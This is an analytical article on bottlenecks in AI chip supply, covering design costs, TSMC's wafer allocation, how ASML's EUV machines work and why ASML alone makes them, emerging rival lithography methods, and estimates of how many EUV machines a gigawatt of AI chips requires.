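International Business Strategies, a consultancy, has estimated that a 5 nm chip costs about $540 million to design, including software and testing. Engineers often call its figures too high, and costs vary widely with how much of an older design a company can reuse. Even so, the estimate helps explain why a custom AI chip makes sense mainly for companies that will fill whole data centres with it. The design cost comes to $540 per chip when spread over a million chips, but $54,000 per chip when spread over 10,000, which is more than many finished accelerators cost.

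A fab costs far more than a chip design. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona and said it would probably pay for "four or more" fabs, including packaging plants. That is up to $25 billion each, or about 45 times the estimated cost of designing a 5 nm chip.

Paying for a fab doesn't give a company the manufacturing process to run in it. Wei said that developing a new generation of manufacturing technology, building capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, have started a project called Terafab to make chips themselves. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC operate any such fab. The talks may come to nothing, but they suggest that even a chip designer rich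 enough to build a fab may want TSMC to run it.

### What AI has done for chip design

OpenAI announced that its Jalapeño chip went "from design to production in nine months", with help from the company's own AI models. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the nine months covered only the work from the first code describing the circuit to tape-out, when designers hand over the finished layout so that mask-making can begin. The full process, from original concept to public announcement, took just under two years. Ho said that teams used to need 18 months to two years to reach tape-out from the first code, often with an older design to build on, while OpenAI started from nothing.

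If Ho's comparison is right, OpenAI saved nine to fifteen months. It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI, because nobody designed the same chip without it, the engineers were very experienced, and they also used conventional design software. Ho's dates are also confusing. He said "that work" began in November 2025 and the first chips were coming online in May 2026, but six months is too short for nine months of design followed by manufacturing. Either much of the design came earlier or "that work" was only part of it.

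A 2021 claim from Google has caused much more argument. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who needed months. Google later named the system AlphaChip and said it had used it in several generations of TPU. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego tested a reconstruction of the method in 2023 and found that commercial software and an older optimization technique often did better. Google replied that the group hadn't trained the system on other chips first and had given it far too little computing power. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued that the original comparisons were weak and that outsiders couldn't reproduce them without Google's private data. Google's use of AlphaChip in its TPUs is good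 evidence that the layouts work, but much weaker evidence that they beat the best alternative.

Faster design can't relieve a shortage of wafers, because a finished layout still has to wait for a place in the fab. It can, however, get more computing out of each wafer:

computing power produced = wafers × working chips per wafer × performance per chip.

Suppose a designer receives 10,000 wafers a month and a new design gives 25% more performance per wafer (both figures invented). Having the design nine months sooner adds as much performance as 9 × 10,000 × 0.25 = 22,500 extra wafers of the old design. This gain is a one-off unless later designs also arrive sooner. They may not, because much of the improvement between generations comes from better manufacturing and memory, which are developed on separate schedules.

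Better design reportedly gives the second version of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip up to 25% more performance per watt than the first. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, this could mean up to 25% more work. But if OpenAI runs the chips at the same speed and uses the gain to reduce power, each wafer provides no more computing than before, and only the electricity bill falls. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, Ho gave efficiency as the main reason for designing the chip.

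### How TSMC divides its wafers among customers

In most shortages, prices rise until some buyers give up, but TSMC has raised its prices less than it could. Wei said in July that he didn't want to squeeze customers out of the market and that they couldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase. TSMC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was still 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, though Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86%. Because price alone doesn't determine who gets wafers, TSMC has to decide how to allocate them.

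TSMC starts with customers' forecasts but doesn't take them at face value. Wei told analysts that every customer tells him the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Each company expects to win market share, and they can't all be right. A buyer who fears a shortage also has a reason to order too much. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. Wei said in October that even after this discounting, demand was well above supply and he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

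Early commitment seems to matter most. In the March 2026 interview, Patel said that Nvidia asked for large volumes well before Google or Amazon did, through orders it could not cancel or return, and that customers may also pay deposits. Such orders move the risk of a slump from TSMC to the customer. Amazon and Google also had delays with some of their own chips. TSMC checked with makers of memory and circuit boards and found that Nvidia had secured those parts too, which made Nvidia's forecasts more believable.

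According to Patel, Google's orders for TPUs rose several times in six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, so suddenly that Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of it was for the AI company Anthropic, whose computing team included former Google employees and, he says, saw the coming shortage before Google's leaders did. Google then released two popular products, the Nano Banana image generator and the Gemini 3 model, and realized that it needed more chips itself. When it asked TSMC for more, TSMC said that it was sold out, that it could perhaps supply 5 to 10% more in 2026, and that anything beyond that would have to be planned for 2027.

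This account is the analyst Patel's reconstruction from data on wafer orders and data centres, which he called "the narrative I've spun myself". His firm sells such data, and neither company has publicly confirmed the conversation. The shortage itself is better supported. In February 2026, TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) described TSMC's 3 nm capacity as fully booked through 2026–2027, so such an answer would have been unsurprising.

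In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company doesn't "play favorites among our customers". Patel thinks it does favour certain products. He says TSMC is keener to make Amazon's general-purpose processors than Amazon's AI chips, because it expects the market for general-purpose processors to grow more steadily. The two claims are compatible, since TSMC could treat customers alike and still prefer one type of chip. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafers between general-purpose processors, GPUs and custom accelerators.

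Rewarding early, firm orders favours large companies, even if TSMC doesn't intend that, because a start-up can't promise billions of dollars for chips it may never sell. Bajarin estimates that Nvidia secured about half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging for 2026, and he says smaller designers are finding that their announced launch dates are only targets. OpenAI got capacity for its first chip, but it had Broadcom as a partner, and Ho said that he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent two years touring fabs and asking for more capacity.

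TSMC's customers can threaten to leave. Tesla plans to use both TSMC and Samsung, and in July Samsung and Broadcom announced a partnership that they valued at more than $200 billion through 2030. In September the head of OpenAI's Korean business spoke of joint chip production with Samsung, but OpenAI then told Tom's Hardware that it hadn't announced any such plan (*OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*). Moving is slow because each foundry has its own design rules, so engineers must redo much of the physical layout and test it again. Wei said that it takes about five years to choose a new process, learn it with test chips and reach volume production. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and an experienced customer moving to a process that already works should need less time. But TSMC is confident enough that it has begun to assert its bargaining power more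 openly, according to people in the supply chain who spoke to Chen (2026) for *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*.

### Design software, CUDA and Nvidia's profits

Chip design also has a chokepoint in its software. Designers can't easily avoid the tools of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, because foundries certify particular tools for each manufacturing process. In May 2025 the American government told all three companies to stop selling to China, but it lifted the restriction about six weeks later. Huawei had said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed replacement tools for processes of 14 nm and above, but the best AI chips use processes below 14 nm.

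A software company can license its design program to one more chip designer at almost no cost and without taking anything from existing users, whereas a wafer that goes to Google can't also go to Nvidia. In the terms defined earlier, design software is a chokepoint but not a bottleneck. Losing access to it can stop a particular country or company from designing chips, but it doesn't limit how many chips the world makes.

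Nvidia's advantages are a better reason to doubt that designs are abundant. Developers have written programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, since 2007, and many would need rewriting to run well on other chips. Nvidia also makes the networking that lets the 72 GPUs in a rack work together, so a competitor that matches the chip may still lose the sale. Some large buyers can overcome these obstacles. Ho said OpenAI's engineers had two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, running on Jalapeño within two months of receiving the first samples. But OpenAI writes its own software and needs to support only a few important programs. A hospital or university with hundreds of older programs would find switching much harder.

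Nvidia makes about twice as much gross profit as TSMC, though one would expect TSMC to take most of the profit if designs were plentiful and manufacturing scarce. TSMC's revenue of $122 billion in 2025 and gross margin of 59.9% imply a gross profit of about $73 billion from all 534 of its customers. Nvidia's revenue of about $216 billion in its financial year to January 2026 and gross margin of about 71% imply about $153 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the components for all the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost only about $53 billion in 2025.

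TSMC charges less for wafers than the market would bear. Nvidia buys them at a moderate price and sells the finished chips to customers who can't get enough of them, so some of its profit comes from having reserved scarce capacity. Patel says that Google has to install many Nvidia GPUs, although TPUs suit it better, because it can't get enough TPUs made. Nvidia makes those sales more because it reserved capacity than because of its designs. But its gross margin was already about 62% in the year to January 2020, before the AI chip shortage, so its designs and software were valuable on their own. Published accounts don't show how much of today's profit comes from reserved capacity and how much from designs and software.

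### What "abundant" can mean

There are more good chip designs than TSMC can make in the quantities customers want. The company is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and turning down orders for chips that already work. If a lack of designs were the limit, leading-edge fabs would be partly idle.

AI chip designs are plentiful in the sense that several companies have them, though they are expensive, hard for a small company to produce and not equally good. If Nvidia stopped selling chips tomorrow, TSMC could offer its wafers to AMD, Google, Amazon and others, which already have designs and masks for the same process. New chips would take about half a year to get through the fab and packaging plant, many customers would have to rewrite software, and the replacements might do less work per wafer. Still, most of the lost output could return within a year or two if memory and packaging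 could switch as well. If TSMC stopped instead, the designers would have nowhere to take most of their designs, and building replacement fabs would take years.

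## How an EUV machine works and why only ASML makes one

An EUV machine does the same job as other lithography machines, but it is hard to build, almost entirely because of the light it uses. EUV light prints much finer detail than DUV light, but almost every material absorbs it, including glass and air. The machine therefore needs a vacuum, a light source unlike any chipmakers had used before, and mirrors instead of lenses.

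### How wavelength limits the size of features

The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is

feature size = k₁ × wavelength / NA.

NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process, such as the mask, the resist and the angle of the light. Engineers can lower k₁, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. For parallel lines with equal gaps, the feature size is the width of one line.

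| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 | Size achieved | k₁ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

The DUV size comes from ASML's *Light & lasers*. The EUV sizes come from conference slides by ZEISS (2024), the German company that makes ASML's optics.

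DUV has almost no room left for improvement. Its NA is above 1 only because water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer, a technique ASML developed in 2003, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. Its k₁ is already close to the limit, so finer lines require several rounds of patterning per layer.

The change from standard EUV to High-NA machines is smaller than the change from DUV to EUV. Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 makes features 1.67 times smaller, so about 2.8 times as many fit in the same area. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* advertises 1.7 and 2.9 times, and ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV* (2024) rounds the second figure up to three.

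### Making light from tin

No lamp can produce 13.5 nm light at the power a fab needs, so the machine makes it by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser. A nozzle fires the droplets, each about 25 microns across (roughly a third of the width of a hair), at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, which emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second, so the droplets fly 1.4 mm apart and arrive 20 microseconds apart. Running all day, the source would use about a quarter of a kilogram of tin.

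Current EUV machines fire two laser pulses at each droplet, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. Patel describes three, which would match a stronger source that ASML is developing for about 2030.

The heat strips 8 to 14 electrons from each tin atom, and the charged atoms emit strongly around 13.5 nm. A dense plasma absorbs much of its own light, which is one reason to spread the tin out first. Polek, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*, tested this by hitting a thin tin foil from behind with one laser to make a loose cloud of tin, then heating the cloud with a second laser. They got up to 35% more usable light than from the foil alone. The laboratory experiment took only two measurements per data point and used a different laser from the one in ASML's machines.

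The German company TRUMPF supplies ASML's laser, in which five amplifiers boost a weak pulse more than 10,000 times, to an average power of over 30 kilowatts. *Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (2021) found in a simulation that at most 4% of the laser's energy became EUV light, which would be 1,200 watts from a 30-kilowatt laser. Patel puts the output of current sources at about 500 watts. Losses on the way out of the source would account for much of the difference.

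The first of those losses is at the collector, a curved mirror like the inside of a headlight, which gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine. The collector faces the exploding tin, so ASML protects it with a stream of gas, mostly hydrogen, that turns stray tin into a gas that pumps can remove. The collector now typically lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, so another part might fail first if ASML stopped servicing its machines.

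### The mirrors

An ordinary polished surface reflects almost none of the EUV light that hits it head-on. ZEISS solves this by coating each mirror with more than 100 layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few atoms thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light. A pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, or roughly half a wavelength, so the reflections come back in step and add up to a strong one.

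The standard pair of materials is molybdenum and silicon, as both Polek and colleagues and *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020) confirm. Patel named molybdenum and ruthenium, adding "if I recall correctly". He may have been thinking of the thin protective cap of ruthenium that manufacturers often put on top.

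Even these mirrors reflect only about 68 to 70% of the light. In a standard EUV machine, the light bounces off four mirrors that shape the beam, then the mask, then six mirrors that shrink the image. Eleven reflections leave 2% of the light at 70% reflectivity (0.7¹¹) and 1.4% at 68%, so the higher reflectivity delivers over a third more light to the wafer. At most about 10 of the 500 watts that leave the source reach the wafer. Patel's count of 18 mirrors is probably too high, or includes other optical parts, because 18 reflections would leave less than 0.2% of the light.

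The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. ASML says that if one were as big as Germany, its tallest bump would be 1 mm high, while ZEISS says less than 0.1 mm. The ZEISS figure fits the technical data better. In slides on the optics of a standard EUV machine, Kaiser (2019) of ZEISS gives a surface deviation of 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) for a mirror 450 mm wide. If the mirror were 850 km wide, the length of Germany, the deviation would be 94 microns, or just under 0.1 mm.

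Even a perfect mirror changes shape as it absorbs light and warms up. The change is often only a few nanometres, but that is enough to ruin a chip, so small motors called actuators continually adjust the position and angle of the mirrors to compensate.

### The mask, the wafer and the vacuum

An EUV mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing pattern on top. Harry Levinson, a lithography specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, says a blank mask costs about $100,000, mostly because so many blanks have defects. The pattern on the mask is four times as large as the one the machine prints. During an exposure, the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions past a narrow slit of light, and the mask has to move four times as fast.

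The mask and the wafer ride on separate stages, which magnets hold up and move without contact. In the High-NA machine, the wafer stage accelerates at 8 g and the mask stage at 32 g, which are two and four times the standard machine's accelerations, according to an ASML text that SemiWiki republished. The standard machine would therefore reach about 4 g for the wafer and 8 g for the mask, so Patel's figure of 9 g for both stages is about right for the mask but too high for the wafer.

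High-NA machines have a disadvantage for AI chips: each exposure covers only half the usual area, about 26 by 16.5 mm, because the optics shrink the pattern eight times in one direction and four times in the other. A chipmaker using one would have to print reticle-sized dies like Rubin's in two halves and join them precisely, or design smaller dies. TechInsights' *EUV's Geopolitical Horizons* treats this as the main question about demand for the machine.

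All of this happens in a vacuum, because air would absorb the light. The vacuum makes every moving part harder to design. The stages can't float on a cushion of air, and engineers have to avoid materials that give off vapour, which could dirty the mirrors. But the machine contains a little gas, which helps keep the temperature stable.

### Lining up the layers

Overlay is how accurately one layer lands on top of another. ASML's machines carry two wafers at a time. While the machine prints on one, sensors measure the other, including the marks left by earlier layers, so the machine can correct for distortion. According to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*, the sensors check the wafer's position 20,000 times a second, to within about 60 picometres, which is less than the width of an atom.

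For its 2021 EUV model, ASML gave an overlay of 1.1 nm between two machines of the same type, and 1.7 nm on real products. The second number is larger because heating, etching and new films distort the wafer between exposures. Patel's 3 nm, mentioned earlier, is looser than either. Since errors in the optics, the mask and both stages add up, each part has to be more accurate than the whole machine. Seaberg notes in *Reticle Stage Actuation Concepts for High Acceleration Trajectories in Next-generation Photolithography Tools* that the stages need sub-nanometre accuracy even while they scan.

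A company that wanted to copy the machine would need to make all of these parts work together. A brighter source heats the mirrors more, a faster stage can shake the optics, and the gas that protects the collector absorbs some of the light. ASML learned to balance these effects over many years, mostly by running machines and finding out what went wrong.

### How the monopoly arose

EUV lithography began outside ASML, in the mid-1980s, when Hiroo Kinoshita and his colleagues at the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first images with this kind of light. American laboratories soon took up the idea. When American government funding declined in the 1990s, Intel organized a group of chipmakers called EUV LLC. From 1997 the consortium paid three national laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia) about $250 million to continue the work, in return for rights to the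 results.

The consortium needed a company that could turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon were the strongest candidates, but American officials didn't want to hand publicly funded technology to Japanese firms, which had recently taken much of the chip market from American ones. ASML, which was smaller and seemed less threatening, joined in 1999 after promising to do research and buy parts in the United States. According to Wikipedia's *ASML Holding*, it then bought Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography company that also had a licence to the research. One of that company's former sites, in Wilton, Connecticut, now makes the part of the EUV machine that moves the mask.

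Nikon and Canon were excluded from the consortium, but both took part in a Japanese research programme and built EUV test machines. Nikon's could print a full-sized field. They gave up around 2010, when volume production was still years away. By then ASML had taken most of the market for DUV immersion machines, which left its competitors with less money for EUV, and the recession of 2008–09 had made this worse. I think the lack of money mattered more than the exclusion, because both companies had shown they could build a prototype without the American research.

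ASML also needed help with the cost. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of the company for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion for research. They were the three largest makers of advanced chips, and their investment in ASML made it even harder for another company to enter the market.

The light source caused the longest delays. Its maker, Cymer of San Diego, kept missing its power targets, and a weak source makes each exposure slow. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 for about €2 billion and took over the work, but the source didn't reach 250 watts, the power needed for about 125 wafers an hour, until 2017. In 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of ZEISS's chip-optics company and to help fund the development of High-NA optics.

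It took a long time to get from a machine that worked to one that was useful in a factory:

- 1995: ZEISS held a workshop on EUV, which many people then considered unfeasible, as ZEISS's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025) recalls.
- 2006: ASML delivered two prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State.
- 2010: It shipped the first pre-production machine, according to Middleton (2024), in *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*.
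- 2018: It shipped the first machine for high-volume manufacturing, according to ASML's annual report for 2025.
- 2019: The first commercial chips made with EUV appeared, by Semiconductor Engineering's account.

The delay between prototype and volume production was therefore about twelve years. High-NA has been quicker. ASML shipped the first parts of the first machine to Intel in December 2023. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was selling processors with some layers printed on High-NA machines. Standard EUV machines can also print those layers, so Intel doesn't yet depend on the new ones. The announcement doesn't give the number of processors Intel has made this way. High-NA has been quicker partly because much of the machine is the same as the standard one, and a newcomer would have no earlier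 machine to build on.

The market is also hard for a second supplier to enter. Only five companies use EUV in high-volume production: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. A challenger would have to persuade at least one of them to risk expensive wafers on an unproven machine, while competing with ASML, which spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025.

ASML's pricing gives these customers less reason to look for another supplier. Patel calls ASML perhaps "one of the most generous companies in the world", because he thinks it has never raised prices faster than its machines improved. His numbers don't quite prove this, since he says the price will have risen 2.7-fold by 2028, from $150 million to about $400 million, while the machine's capabilities have "more than doubled". But ASML's gross margin of 52.8% in 2025 was lower than TSMC's or Nvidia's, even though it has less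 competition than either.

### ASML's own suppliers

ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025. Patel puts the number at over 10,000, which probably includes the suppliers' own suppliers. Most make parts another company could learn to make, but a few would be very hard to replace.

ZEISS is ASML's most important supplier. It has supplied the optics for all of ASML's lithography machines since the late 1980s, and ASML has long warned in its annual reports that ZEISS is its only source for them. ZEISS says it makes its EUV systems only for ASML, so the dependence is mutual.

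The mirrors are hard to copy partly because no one can buy the equipment for checking them. To measure the High-NA mirrors, ZEISS and ASML had to develop a machine that weighs 150 tonnes and works inside a vacuum chamber five metres across. Each mirror weighs several hundred kilograms and takes months to shape, according to ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV lithography*, and ZEISS has to measure its surface several times along the way. The company estimates that it put ten million hours of work into High-NA. A competitor that could find 1,000 people to work 1,650 hours a year each would need about six years to match that. It would also have to deal with more than 2,000 ZEISS patents.

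Industrial lasers of similar power to TRUMPF's exist, but TRUMPF's has to deliver short, precisely shaped pulses 50,000 times a second, all day, without letting reflected light damage its amplifiers. It is probably still easier to copy than the mirrors. The Japanese company Gigaphoton, using lasers from Mitsubishi Electric, built a prototype EUV source that also used tin droplets. Gigaphoton had no customers for it once Nikon and Canon had stopped making EUV machines and ASML had bought Cymer.

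ASML has bought some of its other critical suppliers. In 2020 it acquired Berliner Glas, which makes the clamps that hold wafers and masks flat. A fire at the Berlin factory in January 2022 damaged a production area for EUV wafer clamps. ASML recovered quickly and said it expected no significant effect on that year's output. But the fire damaged only part of the site, and a similar fire in the halls where ZEISS coats or measures its mirrors could be much worse.

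VDL, a Dutch manufacturer, makes the system that moves wafers in and out of the machine. The system is hard to make, mostly because it requires precise machining and clean assembly, but other companies can do both. ASML could therefore replace VDL, though it would take time and money.

### Canon's nanoimprint machine

Canon has returned to the leading edge with nanoimprint lithography, which doesn't need EUV light. The machine puts drops of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a patterned mould into them and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. The finest detail it can print depends on how finely a mask shop can make the mould. The resolution formula doesn't apply because no lens or mirror projects the pattern.

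Canon put its machine on sale in October 2023. It said the machine could print lines 14 nm wide, enough for a 5 nm process, and that better moulds could bring the width down to 10 nm. In September 2024 Canon sent a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium. The memory maker Kioxia has tested the technology for years.

These trials show that nanoimprint can print fine lines, but not that it can make an AI chip at a reasonable cost. The mould touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can spoil the pattern and damage the mould, which then repeats the defect in later prints. The mould is also harder to produce because its pattern has to be the same size as the finished circuit, instead of four times larger. The machine also has to line up dozens of layers. Memory chips are a better place to start because they have spare cells that can replace faulty ones. Semiconductor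 Engineering reports that companies are exploring nanoimprint for specific layers. No company is publicly known to make leading-edge logic chips with it in volume.

### New light sources

xLight, a Californian start-up, wants to replace the tin source with a free-electron laser. This is a particle accelerator that sends electrons at nearly the speed of light through a row of magnets, which make them wiggle and emit light. Engineers can tune the wavelength, and there is no tin to clean up. The company says one accelerator could supply up to 20 lithography machines. In December 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced up to $150 million for a prototype, and xLight was then aiming to expose its first wafers in 2028.

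The physics is well established. FLASH, a research laser in Hamburg, has produced light at about this wavelength since the 2000s. But its average power is far below the hundreds of watts that a single lithography machine needs, so xLight still has to show that its source can reach industrial power and run almost without interruption. A fault in a shared source could stop 20 machines instead of one. Even if xLight succeeds, chipmakers will still depend on ASML, because xLight plans to feed its light into ASML's machines.

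Other researchers want to keep the tin and change the laser. Lawrence Livermore is developing lasers that use the element thulium. Brendan Reagan, who leads the group, told Semiconductor Engineering that they could be five to ten times as efficient as today's, though this is a projection. Polek and colleagues report that wavelengths of 2 to 4 microns perform better in models than the 10.6 microns of TRUMPF's laser, but that near-infrared lasers have so far achieved less than 30% of their predicted efficiency. At the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, researchers are trying to reduce the light lost in the mirrors. Success at Livermore would threaten TRUMPF's position, and success at Okinawa would change what ZEISS makes, but a chipmaker would still need the rest of the machine.

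### Substrate's X-ray lithography

Substrate, based in San Francisco, is the most direct challenger to ASML. It had raised more than $100 million when it announced its plans in October 2025. It uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, and claims to print 12 nm features as well as a High-NA machine can. It wants to use the machine in its own fabs in the United States rather than sell it, and to bring the cost of a leading-edge wafer down to about $10,000 by the end of the decade.

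Substrate supported its claims with images of small printed patterns, which are evidence that its light and resist can produce fine detail. Fine detail was never the main obstacle. IBM printed fine features with X-rays in the 1980s and 1990s, and built an accelerator to do it, but the industry abandoned the method largely because the masks were so hard to make. Their patterns had to be the same size as the circuit and sit on a very thin membrane that bent easily. Substrate has published little about how its masks work. It also hasn't publicly shown a working advanced chip or published independent measurements of its tool's speed, defects and overlay over many layers.

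Substrate aims to start volume production in 2028, three years after it first showed its results in public. ASML took about twelve years to get from prototypes to volume production, even though it already sold lithography machines, had ZEISS as a partner and received money from its largest customers. Substrate would also have to develop a complete manufacturing process for its fabs, which ASML has never had to do.

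## How many EUV machines a gigawatt of AI chips needs

ASML will probably remain the only seller of EUV machines for years, so the growth of AI computing depends partly on how many machines it takes to make the chips. The best-known public estimate comes from Patel, who calculated in the March 2026 interview that about 3.5 machines, working all year, can do the EUV printing for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. A gigawatt of chips is enough to fill a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power. He then calculated that the world could make at most about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030.

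The calculation is simple arithmetic, but several of the inputs are uncertain. The most uncertain is the number of wafers a machine exposes per hour in a real fab, with estimates ranging from under 50 to 220.

### From wafers to machines

By Patel's count, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. An EUV pass is the exposure of one whole wafer for one layer. Patel gives 20 passes for each 3 nm wafer and roughly 2 million passes in total, but he doesn't give the number for the other wafers. It follows from his total:

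| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Passes per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 10 to 15 | 60,000 to 90,000 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | about 820,000 |
| Total | | | about 2,000,000 |

The range for 5 nm comes from two other sources. Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026) gives more than 10 passes. *Terafab*, by a former ASML engineer who writes as fernandovd, assumes 15 for the version of the process that Nvidia used for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. There are so few 5 nm wafers that the choice of figure hardly affects the estimate.

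Subtracting the logic passes from 2 million leaves 810,000 to 840,000 for memory, or 4.8 to 4.9 per DRAM wafer. But Patel's total is a round number. If the true total were 1.9 million, memory would need about 4.3 passes per wafer, and at 2.1 million it would need about 5.4.

Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time. In a year it completes

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 = 591,300 passes.

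Dividing 2 million by this gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. The same machines can make another gigawatt of chips the next year.

### How many layers use EUV

Published layer counts support Patel's figure of 20 EUV layers for logic. TSMC's first 3 nm process used about 25, according to Live in the Future, and a cheaper second version used about 19. Rubin uses a refinement of the second version.

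Five passes per memory wafer is probably a slight overestimate. SK hynix, Rubin's largest memory supplier, uses four EUV layers in its 1b generation of DRAM and plans at least five in the next generation, 1c, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*. TrendForce reports that SK hynix makes its HBM4 with 1b, while Samsung has already moved to 1c.

Samsung planned more than five EUV layers for its 1c memory, but Lee (2025) reported that it had cut the number by 30% from an earlier plan because of yield problems. Micron first used EUV in its own version of 1c, reportedly for one layer. If SK hynix supplies about two-thirds of Rubin's HBM and Samsung most of the rest, as analysts expect, the average is a little over four EUV layers.

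A Rubin system also uses ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor has 1,536 GB of it, or 768 GB per GPU, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an article from Patel's firm. Each GPU has only 288 GB of HBM, but HBM takes three to four times as much wafer per gigabyte, so ordinary DRAM would account for 40 to 47% of the memory wafers. Patel's figure of 170,000 wafers presumably includes ordinary DRAM, and the number of EUV layers in that DRAM depends on who makes it.

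None of this changes the result much. With four passes per memory wafer instead of five, a gigawatt would need 3.1 machines.

### Where the 55,000 wafers go

Patel doesn't explain how he arrived at 55,000 wafers. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts implies 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Each GPU has two large dies, for a total of 800,000 dies. If a wafer yields 25 to 50 working dies, the GPUs need only 16,000 to 32,000 wafers.

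Other chips in the data centre must account for much of the difference. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC also uses its 3 nm process for Nvidia's Vera processors, the switches that connect GPUs within a rack, and chips for optical networking. Low yield on a new product may account for some of it too. Patel hasn't published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that about 109,000 wafers, a quarter of the 3 nm wafers that smartphones will use in 2026, could make 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. At that rate of 6.4 GPUs per wafer, 400,000 GPUs would need about 62,000 wafers, which is close to Patel's number. But both estimates come from the same firm and probably the same model, so this isn't an independent check.

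The number of GPUs in a gigawatt is also uncertain. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts allows 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU, including its share of the building's other power use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* says Nvidia has raised the chip's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. That would leave only 0.2 kilowatts for other processors, networking and cooling, so Nvidia presumably assumes that the GPUs usually run below maximum power.

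### The 200-gigawatt ceiling

Patel starts with 250 to 300 EUV machines already in use. He adds 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and assumes production rises to 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could print 200 gigawatts of chips a year. ASML has raised its production plans since Patel made this estimate.

This is an upper limit, because reaching it would take every machine and leave none for phones, PCs or cars. Patel says that won't happen. He uses the number to test Altman's goal of OpenAI adding a gigawatt a week by 2030. Those 52 gigawatts a year would take about 180 machines, or a quarter of the total. Patel thinks OpenAI could get that share. But if only half the machines went to AI, the limit would be 100 gigawatts, and OpenAI would need more than half of it.

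The total also counts machines from the day they ship. If ASML delivers 100 machines evenly through 2030, they will do about 50 machine-years of work that year, which reduces the ceiling to about 186 gigawatts. The real loss would be larger because ASML takes each machine apart for shipping, and Patel says rebuilding and testing it at the fab takes many months. He also assumes no fab retires a machine before 2031.

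### $1.2 billion of machines and a $50 billion data centre

Patel points out that 3.5 EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt data centre they supply costs about $50 billion. This compares machines that last for many years with a data centre they can supply in one year.

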